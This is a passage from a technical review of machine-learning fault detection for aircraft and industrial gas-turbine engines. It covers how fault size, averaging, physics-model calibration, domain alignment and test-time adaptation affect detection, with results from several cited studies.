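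### Isolation without examples

A fault is much easier to isolate when it affects only one signal. A failed sensor is easier to identify than a damaged turbine, for example, because turbine damage changes most of the readings. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) includes an experiment on a simulated turbofan with 14 sensors. A model trained on healthy data predicts each sensor's reading from the other 13 and four operating variables. It detected only 36.9% of the readings with a sensor fault, many of which were small drifts. When it raised an alarm, it usually named the right sensor (95% interval: 85% to 92%). This is partly because larger faults are both more likely to raise an alarm and easier to isolate, but the result also shows the benefit of knowing in advance what every possible fault looks like.

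When a component fails in a way that was not in the training data, a detector can at least label the fault unknown instead of giving it the wrong name. *LiteInception* (2026), a classifier for 19 known faults in light aircraft, cannot yet do this. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) does it for bearings by dividing a new reading's distance from the nearest known class by its distance from the second-nearest. If the result exceeds 0.3, or the reading is more than three standard deviations from its nearest class, the fault is labeled unknown. This rule needs examples of known faults, and an "unknown" fault may be in a part that never failed in the training data or may just be a new size of a familiar fault.

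Other methods use descriptions of faults instead of examples. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (2025), a review of machine-health methods, covers several of these. They translate readings into features shared by known and new faults, then match those features to the description of a fault with no examples. The review found no dominant approach. For an aircraft engine, the columns of $J$ could serve as descriptions, but faults with similar columns would still be easy to confuse.

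A different approach tests parts of the engine separately. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) starts from a list of which physical equations involve which variables, and looks for sets with more equations than unknowns. With three equations and two unknowns, two equations determine the unknowns and the third can serve as a check. Neural networks learn these checks from data. A fault in the compressor should move the checks that involve the compressor's equations away from zero and leave the others near zero, so the pattern can locate even a fault that nobody has described. The method depends on having enough sensors around each component. If the only checks involve both the compressor and the turbine, the pattern can't show which of the two is faulty.

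## How fault size affects detection

A detector that responds well to the direction in which a fault shifts the readings can still miss the fault, because healthy readings also vary. Its chance of detecting the fault depends on how large the shift is compared with this normal variation.

### The chance of flagging one reading

Suppose that one sensor's residual in a healthy engine follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The scatter comes from sensor noise and from random errors in the healthy model. A fault of magnitude $f$ moves the mean to $kf$, where $k$ is the sensor's entry in the sensitivity matrix $J$. If the detector flags every residual more than three standard deviations from zero, its chance of flagging a faulty reading is

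$$P(f) = \Phi\left(\frac{kf}{\sigma} - 3\right) + \Phi\left(-\frac{kf}{\sigma} - 3\right)$$

The second term covers readings that noise pushes past the opposite threshold, and it is negligible except for the smallest faults. Setting $f$ to zero gives the false-alarm rate, 0.27%.

For the worn compressor in the earlier example, $k$ is 5 K for each 1% of lost efficiency. With an assumed scatter of 2.5 K, the formula gives these chances:

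| Efficiency loss | Shift in outlet temperature | Shift in standard deviations | Readings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 K | 0 | 0.3% |
| 0.5% | 2.5 K | 1 | 2% |
| 1% | 5 K | 2 | 16% |
| 1.5% | 7.5 K | 3 | 50% |
| 2% | 10 K | 4 | 84% |
| 2.5% | 12.5 K | 5 | 98% |

A 2% loss is four times as large as a 0.5% loss, but the detector flags it 37 times as often. Reducing the scatter has the same effect as enlarging the fault. If a better model of the healthy engine halved the scatter to 1.25 K, and the threshold were halved too, the detector would flag 84% of readings with the 1% loss instead of 16%, with no more false alarms.

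The detector has only about a 2% chance of flagging any one reading from an engine with the 0.5% loss, but over a flight of 7,200 readings it would flag about 160, compared with about 20 from a healthy engine.

### When averaging helps

Averaging combines this evidence. If the errors in $n$ readings are independent, their average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With a threshold at three of these smaller standard deviations, the chance of detection becomes approximately

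$$P_n(f) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,kf}{\sigma} - 3\right)$$

Averaging nine readings would reveal the 0.5% loss half the time, and averaging 25 would reveal it 98% of the time. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) averages about 1,000 cruise readings per flight in N-CMAPSS. That should reduce independent noise by a factor of about 32, but it discards brief changes within the flight.

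Averaging can't remove an error that is the same in every reading. If the healthy model's predictions are off by a constant $b$, each residual is

$$r_t = kf + b + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. The average of many residuals approaches $kf + b$, so it never separates the fault from the model error. If the model predicts 2.5 K too little, a healthy engine looks exactly like one with a 0.5% loss. An average of 25 readings would then raise a false alarm 98% of the time. If the model predicts 2.5 K too much, the error cancels the effect of the fault, and averaging only makes the detector more certain that nothing is wrong.

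In practice, the model error may be constant within a flight but differ between flights. If it has a standard deviation of $\sigma_b$, the average has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

which can never fall below $\sigma_b$. A model error of only 1 K greatly limits the detection of the 0.5% loss:

| Readings averaged | Chance of detection with no model error | Chance with a 1 K model error that varies by flight |
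|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 25 | 98% | 22% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 31% |

An error that stays the same on every flight of an engine is easier to correct, because software can subtract it. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* does this by fitting a regression on the operating conditions to each engine's early flights. The correction depends on the accuracy of that regression, so it may fail when the aircraft flies in conditions that the early flights didn't cover.

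### Averaging over flights

Averaging over several flights reduces errors that vary between flights, but it delays the alarm. Simon (2010), in *A Three-Dimensional Receiver Operator Characteristic Surface Diagnostic Metric*, measured this trade-off on C-MAPSS data from 5,000 healthy engines and 600 with a sudden fault in the fan, high-pressure compressor or low-pressure turbine. The faults ranged from 0.5% to 3%. He smoothed the residuals $y$ with an exponential moving average,

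$$\bar y_k = a\,\bar y_{k-1} + (1-a)\,y_k$$

which gives a weight of $a$ to the past and $1-a$ to the newest flight. Once the average has settled, it reduces independent noise by a factor of $\sqrt{(1-a)/(1+a)}$. However, $j$ flights into a sudden fault, it has covered only $1-a^j$ of the shift. Dividing the shift by the noise shows how much the smoothing helps, with 1 meaning no improvement over a single flight:

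| Flights with the fault | No averaging | $a$ = 0.667 | $a$ = 0.905 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Simon's results follow the same pattern. Detection was best without averaging when there was only one measurement after the fault, and with the heaviest averaging when there were 11. Over the whole range, the middle setting worked best. Fan faults were the hardest to detect at every setting.

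An airline therefore has to decide how long it can wait for an alarm. Averaging readings over many flights suits slow wear, but sudden damage may require an alarm on the next flight.

### Adding a physics model to the autoencoder

The 2019 compressor experiments show how much the effects of the operating conditions can hide a small fault. Arias Chao and colleagues tested detectors on DS00, the dataset with compressor efficiency losses of 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%. They gave each detector three alternative sets of inputs:

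- the 17 raw signals, which include the operating conditions
- the raw signals plus 14 residuals, the differences between the measured readings and those of a simulated healthy engine
- 45 values from a calibrated simulation, including estimates of the ten health parameters

The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs. All the detectors except the support vector machine use a one-class network for the score.

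| Detector | Raw signals | With physics-model residuals | Calibrated simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 24.5% | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| Variational autoencoder | 12.9% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Random-weight network | 8.0% | 8.5% | 97.5% |
| Support vector machine | 10.0% | 79.5% | 96.2% |

About 92% of the test snapshots are faulty, so the autoencoder's score of 24.5% is far below that of a detector that always alarms. If it raised no false alarms, it flagged about 18% of the faulty snapshots. With the residuals added, it made at most about ten errors in 740 snapshots. Each fault size has roughly 170 snapshots, so it must have flagged at least about 94% of those with the smallest loss (0.5%).

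With raw signals, the autoencoder's score rose with the size of the fault but crossed the threshold only for losses above 1%. It must have missed many snapshots even above 1%, since flagging every snapshot with a 1.5% or 2% loss would have given an accuracy of about 54%.

Input scaling helps explain the difference. The software maps each signal's range to the interval from −1 to 1. If the compressor outlet temperature varies by 300 K between climb and descent, a 5 K fault moves the raw signal by less than 2% of its range. Healthy residuals vary far less because the simulation has already accounted for the operating conditions, so the same 5 K fault can move a residual well outside its healthy range.

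To check whether varied operating conditions had lowered the raw-signal autoencoder's accuracy, Arias Chao and colleagues retrained it using only data from above 25,000 feet, where conditions are closer to cruise. Its accuracy rose sharply. This supports their explanation, but the restriction also removed the 1.5% fault from the test, because all its snapshots come from lower altitudes. They expect a detector using raw signals to do about as well as one with a physics model when operating conditions are fairly uniform.

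Both autoencoders detected faults almost perfectly from the residuals alone. Calibration mattered more for the other two detectors, and most for finding the faulty component.

### Calibration with a Kalman filter

Calibration estimates the engine's health parameters $\theta$ by searching for the values that make the simulated sensor readings match the real ones. The simulator $S$ calculates these readings from $\theta$ and the operating conditions $w$. It also calculates 18 quantities that the engine's sensors don't measure, such as the burner outlet temperature and each compressor's margin from a stall.

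Arias Chao and colleagues use an unscented Kalman filter, a version of the Kalman filter for nonlinear models. It assumes that the health parameters change by small random steps $\xi$ and that the readings equal the simulator's output plus noise $\varepsilon$:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

$$x_t = S(w_t, \theta_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

For each new snapshot, the filter starts from its previous estimate of $\theta$ and increases the uncertainty slightly to allow for a change in health. It then runs the simulator several times with values of $\theta$ spread around that estimate. These runs give a predicted set of readings, $\hat x_t$, and show how each reading responds to each health parameter. Finally, the filter corrects the estimate in proportion to the prediction error:

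$$\hat\theta_t = \hat\theta_{t-1} + K_t\,(x_t - \hat x_t)$$

The gain $K_t$ is large when the health estimate is uncertain and small when the sensors are noisy. If the compressor outlet is 5 K too hot and the other readings have moved as they would after a 1% efficiency loss, repeated corrections lower the efficiency estimate by about 1%. Allowing larger random steps in $\theta$ lets the filter follow a sudden fault more quickly, but also lets more noise into the estimate.

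This engine has 13 readings that can change with its health, more than its ten health parameters. Calibration would be much less certain with only seven readings, as in the engine that Leyli-Abadi and colleagues simulated.

A simple detector could raise an alarm whenever one estimated health parameter crosses a threshold. Arias Chao and colleagues argue against this because a fault may at first change the rate of wear only slightly, or cause small changes in several parameters that are clear only in combination. Their argument is reasonable for gradual or mixed damage, but each fault in DS00 is a sudden drop in a single parameter. A threshold on the estimated compressor efficiency might therefore work as well as the neural network on DS00, but the study doesn't compare the two.

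### Finding the faulty compressor

To isolate the fault, Arias Chao and colleagues listed the inputs whose reconstruction error was higher than for nearly all healthy data. With raw signals, the plain autoencoder flagged the core speed for the larger losses and also the compressor outlet pressure for the largest. It flagged no signal for the smallest loss, and the variational autoencoder flagged none at any size.

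The physics-model residuals pointed to five signals, including both turbine outlet temperatures. With the calibrated inputs, both autoencoders isolated the fault perfectly at every fault size, identifying only the efficiency of the high-pressure compressor as abnormal.

The isolation came mostly from the Kalman filter. One of the autoencoder's 45 inputs is the filter's estimate of the parameter that the researchers had changed, so the autoencoder only had to detect that this estimate was abnormal. The method is no less useful for this, but isolation depends on the simulator including the right fault. Arias Chao and colleagues expect isolation to get worse for faults that the simulator doesn't represent.

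They also tested how much accuracy depends on good calibration by adding random noise to all ten estimated health parameters. Detection became less accurate as the noise increased, though most models still did better than those using raw signals. The support vector machine was the most robust at signal-to-noise ratios below 30 decibels, where the noise has more than about 3% of the signal's amplitude.

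Random noise is a fairly mild test because it doesn't consistently shift estimates in one direction. A wrong component map or a drifting thermometer could shift the estimate of compressor efficiency in the same direction on every flight. Like the constant $b$ in the averaging example, this shift would look like a fault or hide one.

### Why the perfect score is optimistic

DS00 gives the physics model two advantages that it wouldn't have in service. C-MAPSS both generated the engine data and served as the physics model, so the model's description of the engine was exactly right. The sensor readings also had no noise or bias. A healthy engine's residuals were therefore zero, apart from small random variations in the health parameters. This makes $\sigma$ in the formula for the chance of detection close to zero, so even a 0.5% loss is many standard deviations in size.

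The experiment still shows that a good enough physics model can remove the effects of operating conditions that hide a small fault. It doesn't show how small a fault such a model would find in a real engine. Arias Chao and colleagues note that engine makers often have models validated on many engines in service or on test beds. For a new engine, the model may lack some of the physics. They describe this with an extra error term that depends on the operating conditions:

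$$x = S(w, \theta) + \delta(w) + \varepsilon$$

During calibration, the model error $\delta(w)$ can appear as a change in health. If the simulator predicts an outlet temperature 5 K too low during climb, the filter may lower its estimate of compressor efficiency on every climb. Estimating $\theta$ first and $\delta$ afterwards tends to mix the two, and Arias Chao and colleagues leave the problem of estimating them together unsolved.

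An older benchmark gives some idea of what happens with noisier data. *Aircraft Engine Gas Path Diagnostic Methods* (Simon, Borguet and colleagues, 2013) compared four methods on about 10,000 simulated engines with sensor noise and different amounts of wear. The benchmark included 18 types of fault in components, actuators and sensors. NASA withheld the correct answers, and each method had to stay below one false alarm per 1,000 flights. As in DS00, the methods could use a simulation of the same engine model that had produced the data.

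The methods detected a fault on only 44.7% to 51.9% of the faulty flights, with average detection delays of 4.0 to 4.9 flights. Detection improved and delays fell as the faults got larger, and sudden faults were easier to find than ones that grew over several flights.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 98.7% and 100% on DS00. The benchmark has more fault types and only two snapshots per flight, at takeoff and in cruise. It also scores only the first 10 flights of a sudden fault and the first 15 of a growing one, so every flight before the alarm counts as a miss. Still, the results show that access to the right engine model doesn't guarantee nearly perfect detection. Small faults are again hard to detect once the data include noise and differences between engines.

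### Detection delay when a fault grows

If a fault grows, a detector that misses it at first can find it later. The smallest fault it can detect then determines the delay. Hsu and colleagues measured these delays on 30 N-CMAPSS engines. Averaging their results by component gives the following delays, in flights after the fault began:

| Faulty component | Operating-condition model, combined score | Autoencoder, combined score | Operating-condition model, separate thresholds | Autoencoder, separate thresholds |
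|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | 34.8 (one fault missed) | 45.1 | 23.7 | 28.6 |
| High-pressure compressor | 17.3 | 25.8 | 7.8 | 9.9 |
| Low-pressure turbine | 21.4 | 29.4 | 14.9 | 13.2 |
| All 30 engines | 24.2 (one fault missed) | 33.4 | 15.5 | 17.3 |

With the combined score, the operating-condition model never detected the fault in one of the fan engines. The autoencoder detected it after 67.2 flights, according to the study's table of results, although the text could be read to mean that both models missed it. The operating-condition model's average delay of 24.2 flights leaves out this hardest case, so comparing it with the autoencoder's 33.4 slightly favours the operating-condition model. Without that engine, the autoencoder's average is 32.3 flights, still about eight flights slower.

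The advantage nearly disappeared when each sensor had its own threshold. The operating-condition model detected fan and compressor faults faster, and the autoencoder detected turbine faults slightly faster. The choice of score made a bigger difference than the choice of model.

Some of the shortest delays are too short for the fault alone to explain. Because of the three-flight wait, a fault can't cause an alarm until two flights after the flight on which it begins. With separate thresholds, one turbine engine has an average delay of 1.0 flight for the operating-condition model and 0.0 for the autoencoder, so in at least some of the five training runs, the high scores must have started before the fault. Hsu and colleagues count an alarm as false only if it comes before the fault, and by that count each model has a false alarm on one engine in 30. The number may be slightly higher if it includes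 later alarms whose high scores started before the fault.

The threshold rule also contributes to the delays. Hsu and colleagues average the scores over each flight but base the threshold on the scatter of single readings. As a result, averaging prevents false alarms but does little to reveal small faults. If the residuals are normally distributed, a shift in a single sensor has to reach about 2.6 standard deviations to cross the threshold, however many readings the flight contains. A threshold based on the scatter of flight averages could detect smaller shifts, but it would also be more sensitive to model errors that last for a whole flight.

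Faults start small. In N-CMAPSS, the extra loss at first grows roughly as the number of flights to the power of 1.5, so after five flights a typical fault is less than a tenth of the size it reaches after 24. On one turbine engine the study examines in detail, the combined scores stayed flat for 10 to 15 flights after the fault began. The operating-condition model raised the alarm after 16 flights and the autoencoder after 28.

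Under this growth law, finding faults half as large would cut a detector's delay by about 37%, from 24.2 flights to 15.2. Separate thresholds achieved almost exactly this reduction with the operating-condition model. A fault in another engine could grow much more slowly, so the size of the fault at the alarm is a useful complement to the delay.

### Why a small fault is worth finding

An anomaly detector is least useful for large faults, because they are more likely to push a temperature or pressure past a fixed limit, which the crew or the existing monitoring software will notice. It is most useful when it finds a growing fault before that point, while the airline still has time to inspect the engine and plan a repair.

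An early alarm can also make the fault easier to locate. Using the operating-condition model, Hsu and colleagues found that a compressor fault first affected the temperatures at the compressor outlet and the two turbine outlets. Core speed and fuel flow changed later, and several pressures only towards the end of the engine's life. A turbine fault first affected only the two turbine outlet temperatures. The compressor outlet temperature, which best separates the two faults, typically crossed its threshold 20 or 30 flights later. As the faults grew and affected more sensors, the sensor patterns for faults in different components became more alike.

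All engines wear, so not every small loss needs action. A stable 1% loss of efficiency may matter only for fuel consumption, while a 0.5% loss that doubles in ten flights could be urgent. An early-warning detector therefore has to find small changes and track how they develop.

### Sensor faults in a 2026 test

*Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* includes an experiment on simulated turbofan sensors that gives a rare breakdown of detection by fault size. The data come from a benchmark that Bolemant and Noethen created with a physics-based engine model (*Turbofan Sensor-FDI-Bench*). It contains snapshots of sensor readings taken at cruise from engines that gradually wear, with sudden steps or slow drifts added to the readings as faults.

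The detector predicts each of 14 sensor readings from the other 13 and was trained on data from 140 engines. Its threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores from another 30 engines. The test used 16,800 rows of data from 84 further engines, and 10,707 of those rows had an active fault in one sensor. The table gives the size of each fault in standard deviations of the prediction error on healthy data.

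| Size of the sensor fault | Share detected | Number of faulty rows |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 4.5% | 1,752 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 4.8% | 1,381 |
| 1 to 2 | 8.8% | 2,239 |
| 2 to 3 | 9.6% | 1,513 |
| 3 to 5 | 75.7% | 1,491 |
| above 5 | 100% | 2,331 |
| all sizes | 36.9% | 10,707 |

The detector also flagged 5.1% of healthy rows, so it did no better than chance on faults below one standard deviation. As fault size increased, detection rose even more steeply than it would if the errors were normally distributed. With 14 independent, normally distributed errors, a 5% false-alarm rate would put the threshold near 2.9 standard deviations, and the detector should catch between 18% and 54% of faults of two to three standard deviations, but it caught 9.6%. One possible reason is that a few large errors on healthy rows raised the threshold, while most errors were too small to push a moderate fault over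 it.

The 36.9% is also uncertain, because rows from the same engine aren't independent. Resampling whole engines gave a range of 29% to 45%.

The detector evaluated each row separately. If the errors were independent between flights, averaging four flights would halve the noise, so a steady step of 2.5 standard deviations would equal five standard deviations of the averaged noise. Averaging would help less with a drift, because it would include earlier flights on which the drift was smaller. It would not reduce an error that is the same on every flight of one engine.

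### How a sensor fault differs from a component fault

A worn compressor changes the engine, and the sensors correctly report the new temperatures and pressures. A faulty thermometer gives the wrong temperature for an engine that hasn't changed. In the linear model, with $u_i$ as a list of zeros except for a 1 at sensor $i$, the shifts are

$$\Delta x_{\text{component}} = J\,\Delta\theta \qquad\qquad \Delta x_{\text{sensor}} = b\,u_i$$

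A component fault usually shifts several readings, while a sensor fault shifts only one, unless the engine's controller uses that sensor. For example, a fan-speed sensor that reads too low could make the controller add fuel, which would change how the engine runs and shift other readings too. This doesn't happen in the 2026 data because the faults are added to the readings afterwards.

A combined score can add up the small shifts that a component fault causes in several sensors, but it can't do this for a fault in a single sensor. This difference affects how large each type of fault must be to be detected, so the 36.9% figure can't be used to estimate how many component faults a detector would find.

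The turbofan detector might even be poor at finding component faults. The benchmark's engines wear gradually in several components, so a model trained on them may learn how the readings change together as an engine wears. It could then predict a damaged engine's readings quite accurately from one another. This would help it find a broken sensor in a worn engine, but the wear itself would be hard to detect because it would leave only small residuals.

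Software can replace a faulty sensor's reading with the predicted one, but a mechanic has to repair a damaged compressor. In the 2026 experiment, readings were replaced after correct alarms on faulty rows, including occasional misidentifications. This removed 83% of the total error in the selected readings, though 2.5% of the replacements made the reading worse.

### How average scores hide small faults

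A detector's overall detection rate depends heavily on the mix of fault sizes in the test. In the turbofan experiment, 64% of the faulty rows had faults below three standard deviations. The detector found about 7% of these rows and about 91% of the rows with larger faults. A researcher who tested only small or only large faults could have reported either figure for the same detector and threshold.

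Fault size also affects measures that don't depend on one threshold. The most common is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Simon notes that larger faults generally increase the area, and warns that a method with a larger area can do worse at the low false-alarm rates that engine monitoring needs.

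In the normal model, a detector can have a high area under the ROC curve and still miss many faulty readings. With a threshold of three standard deviations, it misses half of the faulty readings when the fault shifts them by three standard deviations, although the area is 0.97. For a shift of one standard deviation, the area is 0.64 and the detector misses 98%.

The recent paper *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* tests its detector mostly on late faults. It counts only the last 10% of each engine's life as faulty, when the damage is usually largest. Any smaller fault before then counts as healthy or was even part of the training data. The detector flagged between 72.5% and 100% of the faulty windows in four datasets. In the example the paper plots, the reconstruction error begins to rise shortly before the 90% mark of the engine's life and crosses the threshold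 at about that mark. The high detection rates show that the method can recognise an engine near failure, but they are weak evidence of how early it could do so.

The detection rate was also lower where operating conditions varied, at 80% and 73% on the two datasets with six operating conditions, compared with 98% and 100% on the two with one. The paper attributes this to effects of the operating conditions that its correction did not remove. That explanation fits the formula for the chance of detection, because the leftover effects increase the scatter and so make the same fault smaller relative to it.

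A more informative test would fix the false-alarm rate and report detection separately for each fault size and component. It could also give the smallest fault that the detector finds at least 90% of the time. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* gives such limits for its diesel-engine sensors, including about 3.2°C for the intake temperature and 0.155 bar for the intake pressure. An engineer can compare limits like these, but not an average accuracy, with the size at which a fault becomes dangerous.

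## Telling a fault from an unfamiliar but healthy condition

A high anomaly score means only that the readings differ from those in the training data. In most of the tests described so far, the healthy test flights closely resembled the training flights, so almost nothing but a fault could cause a high score. In an airline's fleet, routes, engines and sensors change over the years, and any of these changes can raise a healthy engine's score.

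### Three changes with the same score

Let $H$ be the engine's health state, either healthy or faulty in some particular way. If a fault doesn't change how the pilots fly, the earlier split into two factors becomes

$$p(x, w \mid H) = p(w)\,p(x \mid w, H)$$

Three things can now change:

| Change | What changes in the formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| New operating conditions | $p(w)$ | hotter airports, shorter routes |
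| New healthy behaviour | $p(x \mid w, \text{healthy})$ | ageing, repairs, a replacement sensor, an engine built slightly differently |
| Fault | $H$ | a damaged compressor |

All of the healthy changes occur in service. Ameri, Montana and colleagues, in *Cloud-Enabled Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection for Gas Turbine Faults* (2026), describe monitoring at the British engine maker Rolls-Royce, where over six years the make-up of the fleet changed by about 7% a year and its mix of routes by about 6%. They also point out that some environmental conditions go unmeasured. A change in an unmeasured condition belongs in the second row of the table, because the readings change while the recorded $w$ stays the same.

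The compressor example shows why the score can't separate the three. Suppose an operating-condition model was trained on flights with inlet air no warmer than 305 K. Its average residual per flight has a standard deviation of 1 K across healthy flights, and the alarm threshold is 3 K.

| Case | Inlet | Predicted outlet | Measured outlet | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy engine at a hotter airport, where the model extrapolates badly | 318 K | 835 K | 840 K | 5 K |
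| Healthy engine with a new thermometer that reads 5 K too high | 300 K | 792 K | 797 K | 5 K |
| Compressor with a 1% loss of efficiency | 300 K | 792 K | 797 K | 5 K |

All three cases raise the same alarm, and moving the threshold would affect them equally, so telling them apart takes other information. In the first case, the inlet temperature is outside the training range. In the second, fuel flow and turbine temperatures are normal, whereas a worn compressor would raise them.

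Ageing is the hardest healthy condition to tell from a fault. A compressor that loses 1% of its efficiency over 2,000 flights ends up with the same readings as one that loses it over five flights. Only the speed of the change differs, so someone has to decide what speed counts as a fault.

### Borrowing data from similar machines

One remedy for unfamiliar conditions is to add healthy data to the training set from another machine that has already run under them. *Unsupervised Fault Detection in Varying Operating Conditions* tests this on a fleet of 112 gas turbines. The turbines generate electricity in power plants, so the results are only indirect evidence about aircraft engines.

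Each of the 12 turbines with a stator vane fault supplied two months of its own healthy data, about 17,000 readings. The study measured false alarms on roughly nine later months of healthy data, which included seasons missing from the first two months. It counted a detector as usable if it found the fault and flagged fewer than 15% of the healthy readings. This limit is lenient because, at one reading every five minutes, it allows up to 43 false flags a day.

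| Training data | Usable detectors, out of 12 | Average false-alarm rate of the usable ones |
|---|---|---|
| First two months | 4 | 4.1% |
| First nine months | 8 | 3.1% |
| First two months, then retrained every two weeks | 7 | 0.0% |
| Two months plus a year from the turbine closest by anomaly score | 6 | 6.4% |
| Two months plus a year from the turbine closest by statistical distance | 7 | 5.3% |
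| Two months plus a year from another turbine, with alignment | 10 | 4.8% |

With only two months of data, the detector flagged 82% of the healthy readings on one turbine. Waiting nine months helped, but a third of the turbines still had no usable detector.

Pooling the data of two turbines covers more operating conditions, but the detector also learns to accept the slightly different responses of both turbines as normal. It can then miss a fault in one turbine when the faulty readings would be healthy in the other.

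### Aligning two machines

Alignment is meant to remove the differences between the machines before their data is pooled. An encoder turns each reading from either machine into ten numbers, called features. A second network, the discriminator, learns to predict from the features which machine a reading came from, while the encoder learns to produce features that make this prediction fail. When it fails, the features contain little information about which machine the reading came from.

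The encoder could also fool the discriminator by giving every reading the same features, which would hide all faults. A second loss discourages this by preserving the distances between readings:

$$L_F = \sum_{S} \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i,j \in S} \Big|\, \lVert X_i - X_j \rVert - \eta\, \lVert F_i - F_j \rVert \,\Big|$$

Here $S$ stands for each machine's data in turn, $X_i$ is a reading, $F_i$ is its features and $\eta$ is a scale factor. The encoder minimises $L_F - \alpha L_D$, where $L_D$ is the discriminator's loss and $\alpha$ is a weight. A one-class network then trains on the features of both machines. A faulty reading that was far from the healthy ones before encoding will probably be far from them afterwards, but healthy data can't confirm this.

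With alignment, 10 of the 12 detectors were usable. With the best partner for each turbine, chosen in hindsight, all 12 were usable and none had a false-alarm rate above 1.3%. However, nobody could have picked those partners in advance, because the similarity measures the study used to choose partners had correlations of only 0.2 to 0.45 with the false-alarm rate. A randomly chosen partner gave a usable detector 55% of the time with alignment and 37% without it.

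*Domain Adaptation for One-Class Classification* (Michau and Fink, 2019) compared eight versions of alignment on the same turbines under stricter rules. The score had to cross the threshold twice in a row after the fault, and the false-alarm rate had to be below 5%. Of 1,200 possible pairings, 27% met these rules without alignment and 47% met them with the best version. The distance-preserving loss alone achieved 46%, so the discriminator added little.

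When Michau and Fink chose each partner in advance, by similarity in power output and guide-vane angle, alignment raised the number of usable detectors from four to nine. It also seems to have hidden some faults. The detector without alignment missed one of the 12 faults, while the two best aligned versions missed two and three. Some of the unaligned detector's successes may be luck, because it flagged between 13% and 40% of the healthy readings on seven of the turbines and would soon flag a faulty reading by chance. Still, Michau and Fink warn that a model with very strong alignment may treat real degradation as natural and miss it.

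### Alignment on a simulated aircraft engine

The same approach has been tested once on aircraft engines. In *Unsupervised Transfer Learning for Anomaly Detection*, Michau and Fink (2020) simulated two AGTF30 engines, each on one recorded flight. The first engine was new. In the second, the efficiency and flow capacity of the fan, compressors and turbines were all reduced to 98% of their original values. The detector monitored the second engine but had healthy data from it only for high-altitude cruise. It also had healthy data from the first engine for all five phases of flight. Each of the six faults was a 0.5% loss in the efficiency or flow capacity of the fan or one of the turbines.

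The table gives the share of healthy readings that each detector flagged. The ranges cover different amounts of training data.

| Phase of flight | Cruise data from the second engine only | Both engines, no alignment | Both engines, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent | 92–100% | 0.5–11% | 1.2–1.5% |
| High-altitude cruise | 9–17% | 0–1.1% | 0% |
| Descent | 94–100% | 0–12% | 0% |
| Lower cruise | 100% | 0% | 0% |
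| Landing | 100% | 0% | 1.1–2.5% |

A detector trained only on cruise data flagged nearly all healthy readings from outside cruise as faults. Pooling the data removed most of these false alarms, even without alignment. Alignment mainly improved fault detection. In lower cruise, with a moderate amount of data from the first engine, neither version raised a false alarm, but the accuracies imply that the version without alignment flagged about 77% of the faulty readings, while the aligned version flagged all of them. Without alignment, the difference between the engines may have hidden some faults, because at 2% it was four times their size.

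The method has to assume that the difference it learns between the engines in cruise also holds in climb and descent, where it has no data from the second engine. This assumption is more likely to hold in the simulation, which reduced the same health parameters by the same amount throughout the flight. In a real engine, the gaps between blade tips and casing change as the metal heats up during a climb, and two engines that match in cruise might differ in how these gaps change.

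Michau and Fink give two further limits. The two engines need to supply similar amounts of training data, within a factor of about two or three, which limits how much of another engine's data can supplement a new engine's own. The second engine's data also helps much only if it contains conditions that the first engine's data lacks.

### Adapting during use

Alignment happens once, before the detector goes into use, but conditions keep changing afterwards. Test-time adaptation continuously adjusts a model to the data it receives. One common method, adaptive batch normalisation, rescales the signals inside a neural network to suit the average and spread of each new batch of readings. A fault in the batch changes that average and spread, so the rescaling can remove part of the evidence of the fault.

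Sun and Fink (2025), in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, try to avoid this with a method called TARD. An autoencoder $f$ trains on one system and then stays fixed. It takes in the operating conditions and the sensor readings but rebuilds only the readings. A small second network $g$ trains on a few healthy readings from the new system and adds a correction, so the residual is

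$$r = x - f(x, w) - g(w)$$

During use, only the scaling inside $g$ continues to adapt. Because $g$ receives the operating conditions and no sensor readings, a fault that leaves those conditions unchanged can't alter the correction.

The tests used two datasets from industrial rigs that pump mixtures such as air and water through pipes, with deliberately introduced faults. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

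| Fault | No adaptation | Adaptive batch normalisation | TARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air leakage | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Diverted flow | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Air line blockage | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

For the air leak, adapting to all the signals gave worse results than not adapting, which is expected if the model had partly adjusted to the fault. For the blocked air line, the area under the ROC curve was 0.61 both with TARD and with no adaptation. TARD therefore ranked healthy and faulty readings no better overall than the model without adaptation, and its higher F1 score came mainly from a better-placed threshold.

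In an aircraft engine, TARD would handle new routes and weather better than ageing or a replaced thermometer. Ageing and thermometer replacement change the readings but not $w$, so the correction would stay the same. Counting shaft speed as an operating condition would also be risky, as it is with RAVEN's predictor, because a fault can change shaft speed.

### A threshold for each condition

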